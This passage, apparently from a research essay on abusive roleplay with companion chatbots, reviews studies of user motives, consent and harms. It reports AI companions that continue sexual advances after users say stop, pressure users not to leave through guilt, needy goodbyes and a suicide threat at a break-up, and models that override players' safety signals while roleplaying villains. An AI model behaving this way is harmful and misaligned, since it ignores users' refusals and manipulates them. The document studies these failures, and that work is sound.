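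*Women's Rape Fantasies* (Bivona, Critelli and Clark, 2012) used a sample of the same size and description to test three explanations for why women enjoy imagining something that would be terrible in reality. The results most strongly supported the explanation that these fantasies are part of a more general openness to sexual experience. They moderately supported the explanation that women enjoy imagining themselves as so desirable that someone loses all restraint. They didn't support the explanation that women who feel guilty about sex imagine being forced so that they are not to blame for it. Women with more positive attitudes to sex, higher self-esteem and more fantasies about consensual sex also had more fantasies of being forced.

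The desirability explanation fits possessive characters rather well. A man who is obsessed with the user, and nicer to them than to anyone else, constantly shows them that they are wanted. *Social dominance and forceful submission fantasies*, based on two studies of nearly 900 college students, adds that the fantasies may be about the woman's own power. Dominant women preferred fantasies of forceful submission more than subordinate women did, and the paper suggests that they see the man as a "warrior lover". The paper started from an evolutionary theory that predicted this pattern, but other theories might also explain it. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that women have such fantasies because they are meek.

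In a daydream about being overpowered, the daydreamer invents the attacker, decides what he does and can stop at any time. Roleplay with a chatbot preserves much of this control, because the user picks the character, writes half of the story and can leave. One of Mink and colleagues' participants contrasted this with pornography, where the viewer can't change the video, and called the agency of roleplay with a language model "unparalleled". Another preferred roleplay to books because a book explores somebody else's vision.

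Users have less control than in a daydream, because a language model invents the character's lines and may take the scene somewhere they don't want. This research can also only partly explain the roleplay. The surveys asked about sexual fantasies, while many domineering characters berate, threaten or protect the user without any sex. Bivona's participants were students, studied before chatbots of this kind existed. A fantasy that typically occurs four times a year is also very different from a hobby that takes up two hours a day.

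### Privacy and loneliness

Some people may use a chatbot because they would rather not tell anyone what they like. Kieserman and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for exploring stigmatised interests, such as relationships with unequal power, on Character.AI, but they didn't test it. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study gave more direct evidence, saying that privacy was the main concern for many friends, who run models on their own computers so that nothing leaves the device. Privacy matters particularly to people with stigmatised tastes and to those who live where the law on sexual content is strict.

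Chatbot users also don't have to find someone who shares their tastes and keep that person happy. One participant thought that people often write better than AI but have their own lives and preferences, whereas a chatbot is always available. Another, who felt they were bad at sexting and worried about disappointing the other person, reasoned that the AI isn't sentient, so there was no need to worry about its feelings. These advantages are considerable for someone who wants a scene of domination, because asking another person to play a cruel captor is embarrassing, and that person may refuse or may enjoy the part too much.

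Mink and colleagues recruited most of the 28 participants in these interviews from an online community devoted to AI-generated sexual content, and many made images rather than stories. Eighteen were men and four were women. The researchers acknowledge that participants were likely to think well of their hobby. Privacy is a better explanation for using a chatbot than for choosing an abusive scenario, since a person could be just as embarrassed about wanting a gentle one.

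Loneliness also doesn't obviously explain why someone would pick a cruel character, since a lonely person can choose from any number of kind ones. It clearly brings some people to Character.AI. One Reddit user described being loved and cared for by a partner there for the first time, and another could cope around other people but was eventually alone. Perhaps a jealous lover is attractive because he never loses interest, though no study has tested this.

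Loneliness also seems to matter less for roleplay than for companionship. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and distinguished three types, which were escapist roleplay, attachment to an artificial companion, and compulsive searching for information. So even among people who felt unable to stop, some were mainly absorbed in stories. Kieserman, quoted by NYU Tandon, likewise thinks Character.AI's chatbots are generally more like fan fiction than a replacement for companionship.

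### Replaying distressing situations

Another possible motive is to revisit a bad experience with more control over how it goes. A person who once froze when a partner shouted at them might want to practise answering back, or to play the scene again and walk out. The best evidence for this comes from a single Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' study, who often uses chatbots to roleplay situations that have previously triggered mental health episodes. The user sees the chatbot as a controlled environment where nobody can get hurt, and considers the practice an important part of recovery.

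This user explains the motive clearly but doesn't say whether the situations involved abuse. The people who post on such forums are also self-selected, since those who found the experience helpful have a reason to recommend it, while those who tried it once and felt worse may have left. A scene that one person replays deliberately can also catch another by surprise. In the same study, another user shared a chatbot's description of coercive sexual behaviour and warned others who, like the poster, find descriptions of sexual assault triggering.

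Lee and Joseph found related scenes in which someone discovers that the user has been self-harming and comforts them. The user usually doesn't ask for help but is made to accept it. The user loses control here too, but the stronger character uses his power to look after them, which suggests that being powerless in a story isn't always about being hurt. These scenes may appeal to people who find it hard to ask for help.

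A taste for these characters does not imply past abuse. The psychologist Lehmiller notes in *What Forced Sex Fantasies Mean In the #MeToo Era* that fantasies of forced sex do not necessarily result from earlier victimisation. This is unsurprising, since 62% of Bivona's students reported such a fantasy. Replaying trauma probably matters a great deal to some users and explains only a small part of the scenarios' popularity, but nobody has measured either.

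### When the user is the aggressor

Researchers know much less about users who play the bully, the captor or the violent partner. Character descriptions are a poor guide to this behavior, because a user can be vicious to any character, even one described as a kindly grandmother. Some descriptions make the user the stronger or the violent party, but they are less common than the reverse, and users given more power don't necessarily act aggressively.

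Surveys of sexual fantasy at least show that the interest exists. *Relationship Between Atypical Sexual Fantasies, Behavior, and Pornography Consumption* asked men and women about both their fantasies and their behaviour. These are the shares who reported a moderate or strong level of each:

| | Women: fantasy | Women: behaviour | Men: fantasy | Men: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being dominated | 48.7% | 34.9% | 19.2% | 12.5% |
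| Dominating someone | 20.3% | 20.5% | 34.0% | 26.8% |

Men were more likely to imagine dominating someone than being dominated, and women the reverse. The difference is larger among people who practise sadomasochism. *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior* cites a Dutch study in which 75.6% of the women preferred the submissive role and 8% the dominant one, while 48.3% of the men preferred to be dominant and 33.4% to be submissive. If chatbot users are similar, the shortage of popular characters for the user to dominate may partly reflect who uses Character.AI or who writes for it. But these figures concern sex, and most of the people surveyed presumably had willing partners in mind, so they are weak evidence about someone who wants to humiliate a chatbot that plays an unwilling victim.

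The same person may enjoy both the dominant and the submissive role. One of Mink and colleagues' participants liked being able to play a dominant character in one story and a submissive one in the next. This fits Joyal and colleagues' finding that fantasies of dominance and submission tend to occur together. Such users may be drawn to power itself and may not much mind which character has it.

There is even less evidence for other possible motives. A user might want revenge on a character who resembles someone in their own life, or might be venting anger unrelated to the story. The FlowGPT study's category of violent thoughts could cover either. Some people also like to see what they can make a model produce. One of Mink and colleagues' participants trained an image model on extremely violent pictures and enjoyed succeeding at something others had found difficult. That participant had also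 made fake intimate images of real people without their consent, so may not be typical of people who play villains.

The explanations for playing the victim don't fully apply to users who play the aggressor. Winning a cruel man's love is a standard romance plot, but a user who plays the cruel man doesn't face the same obstacle. The aggressor also doesn't need fiction to make a frightening situation safe for themselves. Fiction does provide a victim who can't be hurt, assuming the chatbot has no feelings. Existing studies don't show whether people choose fiction for that reason or because they want to hurt someone and a chatbot is available.

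### Which kind of demand the evidence supports

People want these scenarios. They write them in large numbers, return to them and upvote them, and novels with similar plots sell well. This conclusion would hold even with a fairly large error in the message counts, but the counts don't show how many people are involved. They also don't show that abuse is the main thing people want from character chatbots, since many popular descriptions contain no abuse.

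Many people probably also want these scenarios partly because they are fictional. The research on fantasy and the interviews with makers of sexual content suggest this, as does the Reddit user who replays distressing situations because nobody can get hurt. But this evidence is indirect, and nobody seems to have asked a representative group of people who chat with violent partner or possessive husband characters why they do it, or whether they would still want to if they couldn't stop the story.

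There is very little evidence that users want real mistreatment. Users who describe on Reddit how a chatbot became coercive without being asked are mostly annoyed or upset, whereas people who wanted mistreatment should welcome it. Far more users complain that Character.AI's chatbots aren't sexual enough, but they are asking for more of a story they chose. Women in Joyal and colleagues' survey were less likely than men to want to act on their fantasies, according to BioSpace's *Sexual Fantasies*. Many people do act on fantasies of being dominated, as the figures above show, but agreeing to submit to a partner is different from being abused by one.

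*Psychological factors predict women's interest in violent erotica* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of women's responses to written pornography. Women who had seen more violent sexual media, or who believed more strongly in myths about sexual assault, were more aroused by stories about nonconsensual sex. The study can't show whether the media shaped the taste or the taste led women to the media. Being aroused by such a story is not a wish to be assaulted, even in someone who holds false beliefs about assault. But we should hesitate before calling every such taste harmless, because some users may bring mistaken ideas about real abuse to the fiction. A company can't identify those users by their choice of a mafia boss character.

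## The difference between depicted abuse and abusive treatment of the user

People who enjoy cruel characters in stories rarely want cruelty directed at themselves, but on a chatbot platform both come as messages from the same character. For example, a character playing the user's mafia husband might say, "You're not going anywhere." The user may have wanted that line as part of the story, or may have just said they need to go to bed, in which case the line is directed at the actual user.

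### Three kinds of consent

Depicted abuse happens inside a story the user has chosen to play. In abusive treatment, the chatbot coerces, degrades or pressures the actual user against their wishes. Arguments about the difference often run three questions together:

1. Does the fictional person consent to what happens in the story?
2. Does the user consent to playing the story?
3. Does the product respect the user outside the story?

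Whether a character consents, whether the user wants the scene, and whether the AI respects the user are separate questions. In the *Call of Duty* scenario where soldiers torture a prisoner, the prisoner doesn't consent, but the user who plays the prisoner may be enjoying a tense war story. Two characters can also willingly have sex when the user wanted a detective story. And a companion that is always sweet can still disrespect the user by making them feel guilty for logging off.

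Whether a user has consented to abusive roleplay usually depends on several conditions. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) uses a definition of affirmative consent from feminist writers, who hold that it must be voluntary, informed, specific, revertible and unburdensome. Because consent is specific, a user who agrees to roleplay with a jealous husband hasn't agreed to everything a jealous man might do. Consent is revertible if the user can change their mind halfway through, and unburdensome if saying so takes little effort. Informed consent is the hardest to achieve with a chatbot, because nobody knows in advance what the model will generate.

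### Five test cases

| Case | Does the fictional person consent? | Does the user consent to the story? | Does the product respect the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jealous lover the user chose | Often not | Yes | Yes, if the jealousy stays in the story |
| A companion that turns possessive when the user tries to leave | There may be no story | Not to this | No |
| A family story that turns sexual unprompted | Varies | Not to the new turn | Depends on what follows an objection |
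| A violent scene the user wanted and then wants to stop | No | At first | Only if the scene stops |
| A survivor who replays an assault and becomes distressed | No | Yes | Perhaps, and the user may still suffer |

A jealous lover is easy to treat as fiction until his jealousy is about a real person in the user's life. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman also had a human boyfriend. Her companion demanded to know why she had another man, so she began to call the boyfriend her "boy best friend", and it reacted a little better. When she travelled to the boyfriend's city, the app sent her notifications, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?", which she disliked. The jealousy might have been fun in a story, but here it was about her actual life, and it had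 led her to change how she described a real person.

Another woman in the study tried to break up with her companion, a user-made character based on a mentally ill figure from a novel. She didn't know the book, and at first he seemed like a gentleman. Later he called her an idiot and told her to change out of a dress she planned to wear to a party. When she wanted to end the relationship, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real but was frightened anyway, and is now scared to try another AI relationship. The threat put pressure on her to stay when she was trying to leave. Playing a disturbed character faithfully would be a good defence for the chatbot if she had known about the character and wanted that scene, but she hadn't.

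The family story that turns sexual involves no consent from the user at all, though a single bad turn isn't necessarily abusive treatment. Human improvisers misread a scene too, and apologise. What matters is the next reply. If the user objects and the character drops the subject, the product has made an unpleasant mistake and corrected it. If the character carries on, the user is now under pressure. (If the story sexualises a child, the user's consent can't make it acceptable.)

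In the violent scene, the user consented at first but has since withdrawn that consent. This can be hard to recognize because a prisoner in a story would also say "stop". A model that continues after the prisoner begs for mercy may be doing what the user wants, but if the user steps out of the story and says they no longer want to play, continuing ignores a clear refusal.

The survivor's case is the hardest because it can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. The user chose the scene and could have stopped it, and the chatbot did as they asked. One Reddit user finds such replays helpful for recovery, but another person could find the same exercise awful. So a scene can be unsafe even when the user consents to it, and their distress doesn't prove that the product mistreated them. A considerate human partner would probably notice the distress and ask whether to go on. The three questions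 about consent don't settle whether a product should show the same care.

### Reports of unwanted conduct

On Character.AI, the evidence comes mostly from complaints on Reddit. Kieserman and colleagues found a small group of users who were surprised or annoyed at how easily chatbots steered a scene towards romance or sex. For many, this only spoiled the story, but others were disturbed, particularly when flirtation appeared in family roleplay they had meant to be wholesome. The researchers didn't count these incidents, so we can't tell from the posts what share of chats go wrong.

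The largest collection of harmful conduct concerns the companion app Replika. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users posted to Reddit, mostly as screenshots, between March 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers developed a list of 13 harmful behaviours from a random sample of 2,000 excerpts, and the language model GPT-4o coded the rest. The study found harmful behaviour in 10,371 excerpts, or 29%, and sorted it into six categories.

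| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial acts (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | False claims about the world or about the chatbot itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults and hostility (6.4%), biased opinions (3%) |
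| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging, acting out or making light of either |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on the user, or implying it |

The 29% doesn't measure the share of conversations in which Replika mistreated someone. People post screenshots of striking moments, not ordinary ones. The language model also seems to have labeled excerpts as harmful more readily than the human coders, who found harm in only 23% of their sample. Most importantly, Zhang and colleagues counted potential harm as well as actual harm, so an excerpt could qualify even if the user was enjoying it. In one example, the user hands Replika a joint in a roleplay and Replika plays along.

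The taxonomy also assigns the chatbot one of four roles. It is a perpetrator if it starts the harmful behaviour and carries it out, and an instigator if it starts the behaviour by encouraging the user. It is a facilitator if it joins in something the user started, and an enabler if it only approves or fails to object. A model that plays a captor at the user's request would be a facilitator. The roles help assign blame, but they don't establish whether the user consented, since people can welcome a twist the chatbot introduced and can come to hate a scene they began themselves.

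Some of the subcategories come much closer to abusive treatment. Sexual misconduct mainly means advances that continued or began against the user's stated wishes, though it also covers sexual conversations involving minors. It accounts for 1,678 excerpts, just under 5% of the collection. Another 639 excerpts involve control. When one user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. Physical aggression is harder to interpret because most of it took place in roleplay. One user wrote that they fell to the ground, and Replika responded by shooting them in the head. This would be an ordinary move in a gunfight, but the user was plainly shocked.

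Replika's app reviews are clearer evidence that the conduct was unwanted, because the reviewers were complaining. Namvarpour and colleagues started with 154,315 English-language Google Play reviews from 2017 to 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, kept the negative ones and used a language model to pick out complaints of sexual harassment. They then checked the model's choices by hand, which left 800 reviews to analyse.

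In 177 of these, users described persistent advances that often continued after they had said "no" or "stop". Another 106 concerned unwanted photos that the chatbot sent or asked for. In 85 reviews, the app's safety measures had failed. Users had voted down offensive replies, told the chatbot to stop, or set the relationship to "friend" or "brother", but the flirting continued. Even some people who had paid for the romantic partner setting complained. One of them had spent $5 on it and had agreed to romance, and possibly to sex, but not to what followed, which the user described as assault by roleplay.

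No more than about 3% of reviews in any month mentioned sexual harassment. This probably isn't a good estimate of how many users experienced it, because most people never write a review, and those who do are often angry. The researchers also didn't check the reviews that the language model hadn't flagged. But the complaints are consistent about what went wrong, and many users said their objections were ignored, which is much more serious than misjudging the mood once.

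Both Replika studies stop in 2023, and chatbots have changed a lot since then. Chen and Hiniker provide newer evidence from a wider range of products, including Character.AI, Kindroid, CrushOn.AI, ChatGPT and Grok. Their 16 participants came from seven countries, and 13 shared parts of their chat histories. Several of the old complaints reappear in this study. One woman told a character to stop making sexual remarks while they were cooking dinner in a story, and he apologised but soon began again. Another said her companion turned every topic into something sexual and, when she objected, told her that sexuality was part of his nature.

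She also described a scene in which she was a student trying to follow a lecture and he was the professor. He could think only about the male student sitting beside her, and then made her defend herself against accusations of unfaithfulness. Here the story was about a lecture, and the jealousy derailed it.

A sample of sixteen people can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through online communities and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share. Not all the participants were unhappy. One said his companion helped his mental health enough to be worth $40, and another picked an app because it could make explicit images. The study does show that possessive and coercive behaviour hasn't been confined to Replika or older models.

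### How a story can turn into mistreatment

Four mechanisms could explain why a chatbot that is good at depicting abuse might also mistreat the user. The evidence for them is uneven.

The first is that the model stays in character when it should step out. Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RoleFUZZER*. They asked three models to play the antagonist in a game and gave each the same four principles: maintain menace, stay in character, respect the player's safety signals, and keep the intensity right for the genre. Another model simulated the players in 240 conversations with each antagonist. The two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B, overrode the players' safety signals. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake and broke character.

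This shows that a model can go on playing a villain after the player has signalled discomfort, even when instructed to respect the signal. Most characters on public platforms probably have no such instruction. The method is designed to find user behaviour that is likely to cause failures, so it can't show how often they happen in normal play. The same behaviour may explain the reports from real users, but that is only an inference. The companion who called sexuality part of his nature sounds like a model defending its role, but he could have said it for other reasons.

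It is plausible, but untested, that models continue a scene after a refusal because they imitate genre fiction. Language models learn from existing text, and in a good deal of romance and fan fiction, characters who first refuse later agree. One Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' study speculated that Character.AI's models had learned from "dubcon" stories, in which consent is dubious. Imitation might also explain why AI lovers act jealous and break-ups with them become melodramatic. But none of these studies examined the models' training data or compared models with different training.

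There is better evidence that chatbots go along with the user's last message. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations that people had posted as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. It used software to score each message for emotion and harmful content, and found that the chatbot's scores tended to rise when the user's did. The chatbot played along with extremely sexual or violent messages roughly 60% to 70% of the time. It played along with harassment about 45% of the time and rarely refused.

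The link is statistically solid but modest. For sexual content, a one-point rise in the user's score went with a rise of about 0.2 in the score of the chatbot's reply. The figures for playing along are rough, because the model that classified the replies agreed with human judges only 61% of the time. A user who wants a violent story is also asking the chatbot to play along. This becomes a problem when slightly stronger replies gradually take a scene further than the user meant to go.

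Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges. Their counts support this for sexual content but much less for violence, where 662 users and 623 chatbots sent their first extreme message in the opening turn. A screenshot may also begin halfway through a story, which makes it hard to know who started the harmful exchange.

If a model tends to agree with the user, the user should be able to end a scene just by saying so. The complaints about "stop" suggest that this often doesn't work. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user responded to a rough kiss with "STOP", and Replika asked whether it should stop, so the user had to say it again. One likely reason is that the model takes the word as a line in the story. This explanation fits the reports, but nobody has tested it on them.

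The last mechanism is design for engagement. Companies earn more from subscriptions, advertising or paid messages when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test in which a language model chatted with companions on six popular apps, including Character.AI, Chai and Replika, and said goodbye after four exchanges. The companions responded manipulatively to 37% of 1,200 goodbyes. Some replies appealed to guilt, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described physical restraint.

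The researchers then tried such replies on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. After saying goodbye, people engaged up to 14 times as much as they did without the manipulation. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. These experiments show that the tactics exist and can work even on someone who wants to leave.

These findings don't show that companies put the tactics there on purpose. People also ask "leaving already?", so a model could pick up the habit from ordinary conversation. De Freitas and colleagues also found that manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was coercive or needy. A possessive companion may therefore be bad for business in the long run.

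The payment prompts are better evidence of design. In 93 of the Replika reviews, users complained that the chatbot began romantic or sexual talk and the app then offered them a subscription to continue. Some received a blurred photo that they had to pay to see. A model can flirt without anyone planning it, but the company must have built the blurred photo and the payment screen. Complaints rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and fell after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. By contrast, a participant in Chen and Hiniker's study found that arguments with her AI boyfriend used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with him. The company set the message limit, but we don't know whether it made him quarrelsome to sell more messages.

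### Negotiation, stop words and care afterwards

People who act out domination and submission together also need to tell a refusal in the scene from a real one. They typically negotiate beforehand, and distinguish soft limits, which need caution, from hard limits, which are ruled out. They agree on a stop word, usually one that wouldn't come up in the scene, so that "no" can remain part of the play. Afterwards they look after each other. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companion apps adopt these practices, along with regular check-ins and a traffic-light signal for how comfortable the user is.

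Chatbot users can already do some negotiating by stating their limits in the opening messages, in their persona or in a pinned memory, and they expect this to work. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) looked at what Character.AI users want from their chatbots and found that about one post in ten concerned control over sensitive topics or personal information. Some users wanted to see how violent a scene the filter would allow, so setting a boundary can mean allowing material as well as excluding it.

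But a stranger may have written the character, and the model may not keep to what the user has asked for. The risk is greater in a long chat, where the model may lose the user's early request to avoid threats but keep the creator's instruction to be obsessive. A human partner can forget a limit too, but probably not because of the conversation's length.

A stop word only works if the system responds to it. Replika had phrases that were supposed to halt a conversation, but users reported that the chatbot continued anyway. In Ghate and colleagues' tests, an explicit instruction to respect safety signals wasn't enough for two of the three models. An app could avoid this weakness by detecting the stop word and ending the scene without relying on the model.

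Care afterwards is the hardest to reproduce. A chatbot can produce comforting text, but the user has to stay and ask for it, and the comfort may come from the character who has just hurt them. Human partners can also hear a change in someone's voice or notice that they have gone quiet. A text chatbot has only the messages, and an upset user may send fewer of them, which looks the same as a user stepping away for some other reason.

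One large advantage of a chatbot over a human partner is that it can't physically restrain the user. If a human partner ignores a stop word, the other person may be unable to get away and may be injured, while a chatbot user can put down the phone.

### Whether being able to leave is enough

An obvious reply to the worries about mistreatment is that the user is always in charge, because they can edit the story, ask for a different response or close the chat. This is true for many unwanted turns. The Reddit user whose character proposed marriage after one compliment can get another response in a few seconds. Someone who is bored or annoyed by a mafia husband on Character.AI can switch to another character and lose very little.

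De Freitas and colleagues looked at real conversations with three chatbots and found that only 12% to 23% contained a goodbye. A user who closes the app without a word gives the character no chance to plead with them to stay. But users were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations, and in the longest ones more than half did. Pressure at the moment of leaving therefore falls mainly on the people who are most involved.

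The controls also work only after the user has read the content. A user can replace a description of sexual coercion, but for a survivor of assault, having read it may be the harm that matters. Having to correct the same advance every few messages is also a burden. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users were uncertain about which roleplay involving coercion or abuse was acceptable, and argues that companies shouldn't leave these decisions to users alone. But an adult can be unsure whether a violent story is in good taste and still know that they want it to stop and be able to refuse.

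Leaving is harder for someone who is attached to a companion or uses it compulsively. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another wanted to give up Kindroid but went back because his companions seemed so lifelike. Six of the 16 participants had ended their relationships by the time of the study, but for them leaving meant losing a partner, which is a lot to give up to avoid unwanted behaviour.

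How convincing the reply is depends on what the user would have to give up by leaving. It is convincing for a story among strangers' characters, where the user can easily abandon an unwelcome scene. It is weaker for a long relationship with a single companion. It fails altogether when a companion answers a break-up with a threat of suicide, because the threat pressures the user not to use the exit that is supposed to protect them.

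## Whether playing out abuse harms adult users

An adult can choose a story about a violent husband, enjoy it and stop whenever they like. The chatbot hasn't mistreated this person, but the story could still harm them, perhaps by making a real partner's jealousy seem normal or by taking up every evening. It could also help them or have no effect.

No experiment or longitudinal study seems to have directly tested whether playing out abuse with AI characters harms adults. In January 2025, *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* noted that no reliable source described how or why people exchange sexual messages with AI, or whether it has consequences for them. Research on chatbot companions has grown a good deal since then, but most of it measures how much people use them and for what purpose, not whether the characters are kind or cruel. Researchers could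 randomly assign willing adults to a gentle or a domineering character, just as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play games for three weeks.

### Four competing hypotheses

| Hypothesis | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation: abusive stories make abuse seem normal | After months of play, people tolerate control and violence more than people who played gentle stories | Both groups' attitudes change equally, or not at all |
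| Relief: the stories ease distress or bring insight | Distress falls further than after gentle stories, and stays lower | People only feel better briefly, or feel worse |
| Selection: the stories have no effect but attract people already at risk | Differences exist before the first chat and don't grow | Differences appear among people assigned to the stories at random |
| Dependence: the harm comes from lost time and lost control, whatever the theme | Compulsive players of gentle and abusive stories do equally badly | With equal use, players of abusive stories do worse |

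Several of these hypotheses could be true of different people. The same person could also find relief in a story at first and later be unable to stop. The hypotheses make different predictions, but a survey taken at one moment usually can't distinguish between them. For example, if fans of possessive characters are more likely than other people to see jealousy as a sign of love, the stories may have taught them this, or they may have chosen the stories because they already believed it.

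The argument that roleplay normalises abuse usually starts from how agreeable chatbots are. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points out that users don't have to negotiate with a chatbot, which may affirm whatever they say, however taboo. Frequent contact with such a partner could make real people, who have their own wants, seem harder to deal with. This concern applies more to an adoring companion than to a domineering CEO character, who resists the user and whose risk is that the user gets used to his behaviour.

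### Wellbeing among Character.AI users

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Of these, 237 donated their chats, which totalled about 465,000 messages in 4,664 sessions. Language models summarised the sessions and sorted them by theme. Romantic or intimate roleplay appeared in 68% of sessions and "risky and dark roleplay" in 30.7%. The second category covers all illicit and taboo scenarios, not only abuse, and people who donate their chats may not be typical users.

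The survey measured wellbeing with questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. Among people who used chatbots equally intensively, those who used them mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than those with other main purposes. The regression coefficient was −0.48, almost the same as for being single (−0.47). By contrast, more intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing (0.27). The measure of intensity includes how far chatbots are part of someone's daily routine, so it may reflect enthusiasm as well as hours. The positive link disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from the donated chats instead of the survey.

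These results are mildly reassuring about roleplay, since the people who did worse were those who wanted a companion, not everyone who chatted a lot. But roleplay and companionship overlap. Romance turned up in most of the chats from people who said they came for entertainment. The statistical models also compare people by companionship, intensity and self-disclosure, not by how dark their stories were. And the survey can't show cause. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on chatbots may lead people to neglect their friends, or that unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion.

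*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Intensive use at the start didn't directly predict lower wellbeing at the end. However, intensive users tended to remain so, and those who were intensive users at the follow-up spent less time with others in person and had slightly lower wellbeing. The indirect effect of early use on later wellbeing, through continued use, was tiny (about −0.03, standardised).

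This is the best evidence so far for the dependence hypothesis, but it isn't strong. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so some users may have lost touch with friends before turning to chatbots. Almost two thirds of the original participants didn't respond, and we don't know how they were doing. The study also doesn't separate users who spent the year roleplaying with a mafia husband character from those who roleplayed with a kind one.

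Two studies of Reddit posts are more worrying. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched users of companion chatbots with similar people and compared how their posts changed. Companion users expressed more depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, though their posts also became more readable and used more social language. Matching reduces selection bias but can't remove differences that never show up in posts, and people who join a sympathetic forum may become more open about their problems. Agarwal and Zhou (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, analysed 248,830 posts and found that the role a chatbot plays matters. Posts about AI soulmates described emotional support but also manipulation, distress and strong attachment. If that finding holds up, time spent with a chatbot can't fully explain the harm, but we can't tell from the label "soulmate" whether the character was abusive.

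Chu and colleagues, who collected shared conversations ranging from affectionate to abusive, also studied who takes part in companion forums. They used overlaps in membership to place Reddit communities on scales such as young to old. They based the coping scale on pairs of similar forums, such as one for people struggling with alcoholism and one for people recovering from it. Companion forums were younger, more male and closer to the poor-coping end than forums about human relationships. About 41% of the companion forums' links to other forums led to mental health communities. These findings fit the selection hypothesis, but they describe forums rather than individuals, and the data end in 2023. They also can't show whether people were struggling before they found the chatbots.

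### Compulsive roleplay

In their study of addictive chatbot use, Shen and colleagues classed 125 of 334 Reddit entries as mainly escapist roleplay, more than any other type. Some of the people who wrote these entries described symptoms, as did people attached to a companion.

| Symptom | Escapist roleplay (83 entries) | Attachment to a companion (58 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots dominate thoughts and behaviour | 66% | 47% |
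| Use interferes with other activities | 34% | 33% |
| Failed attempts to cut down | 23% | 22% |
| Distress when unable to use them | 17% | 22% |
| Difficulty managing emotions | 17% | 36% |

Roleplayers seem to have been more preoccupied, while people with AI companions had more trouble with their feelings. But everyone in the sample had already described their use as addictive, so the table can't show how often roleplay becomes compulsive.

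Users in these accounts were usually attracted by endless stories that they could make exactly as they wanted. One person built a perfect world with no problems in it. Another thought constantly about a slow romance with a television character. Abuse is not prominent in the published examples, though one user did recreate scenes that brought back feelings connected to trauma. This suggests that gentle stories can be just as absorbing as violent ones, as the dependence hypothesis predicts. The evidence is weak, though, because Shen and colleagues didn't compare themes.

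In 22 entries, users already had a history of maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasising so much that it interferes with life. One of them said that Character.AI made the problem far more intense, so that person's case involved both selection, because the daydreaming came first, and harm.

Kieserman and colleagues collected 830 posts about Character.AI "addiction", a word users applied to themselves without a diagnosis. Users described losing sleep, hobbies and time with friends. One had averaged almost seven hours a day in the hope of curing their loneliness and ended up lonelier. Others defended their heavy use, including one who was grateful that it had drawn them away from other addictions that did real damage. If this is accurate, long hours of roleplay, even with an abusive character, could be better for some people than what they would otherwise be doing. Many posts mention classes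 or homework, so some of the complaints probably come from teenagers.

When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, users reacted with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a clinical review, compares this reaction to withdrawal but doesn't treat withdrawal as a diagnosis. The distress could equally be grief, since a company had abruptly changed someone they regarded as a partner. People may also be angry about losing something they enjoyed and used in moderation.

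### Lessons from violent video games

Researchers have argued for decades about whether acting out violence in games makes people violent. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, combined 28 samples from earlier studies that had followed a total of about 21,000 young people over time. Violent gaming predicted later aggression with a correlation of 0.059, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Gaming could therefore account for about a third of one per cent of the differences in aggression, a share found by squaring the correlation.

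An earlier meta-analysis had put the figure at 0.078. The two results are close, and the dispute is mostly about what such a small number means. The earlier team considered it a meaningful long-term effect, whereas Ferguson told Scientific American that it was too small to mean much. Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in longer studies, which counts against the idea that small effects add up over years of play. In studies that followed more of the recommended methods, the correlation was 0.012, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before starting, Drummond's team had chosen 0.10 as the smallest effect worth taking seriously. One reviewer wanted this threshold to be about 0.04 and another about 0.2, so two experts could draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

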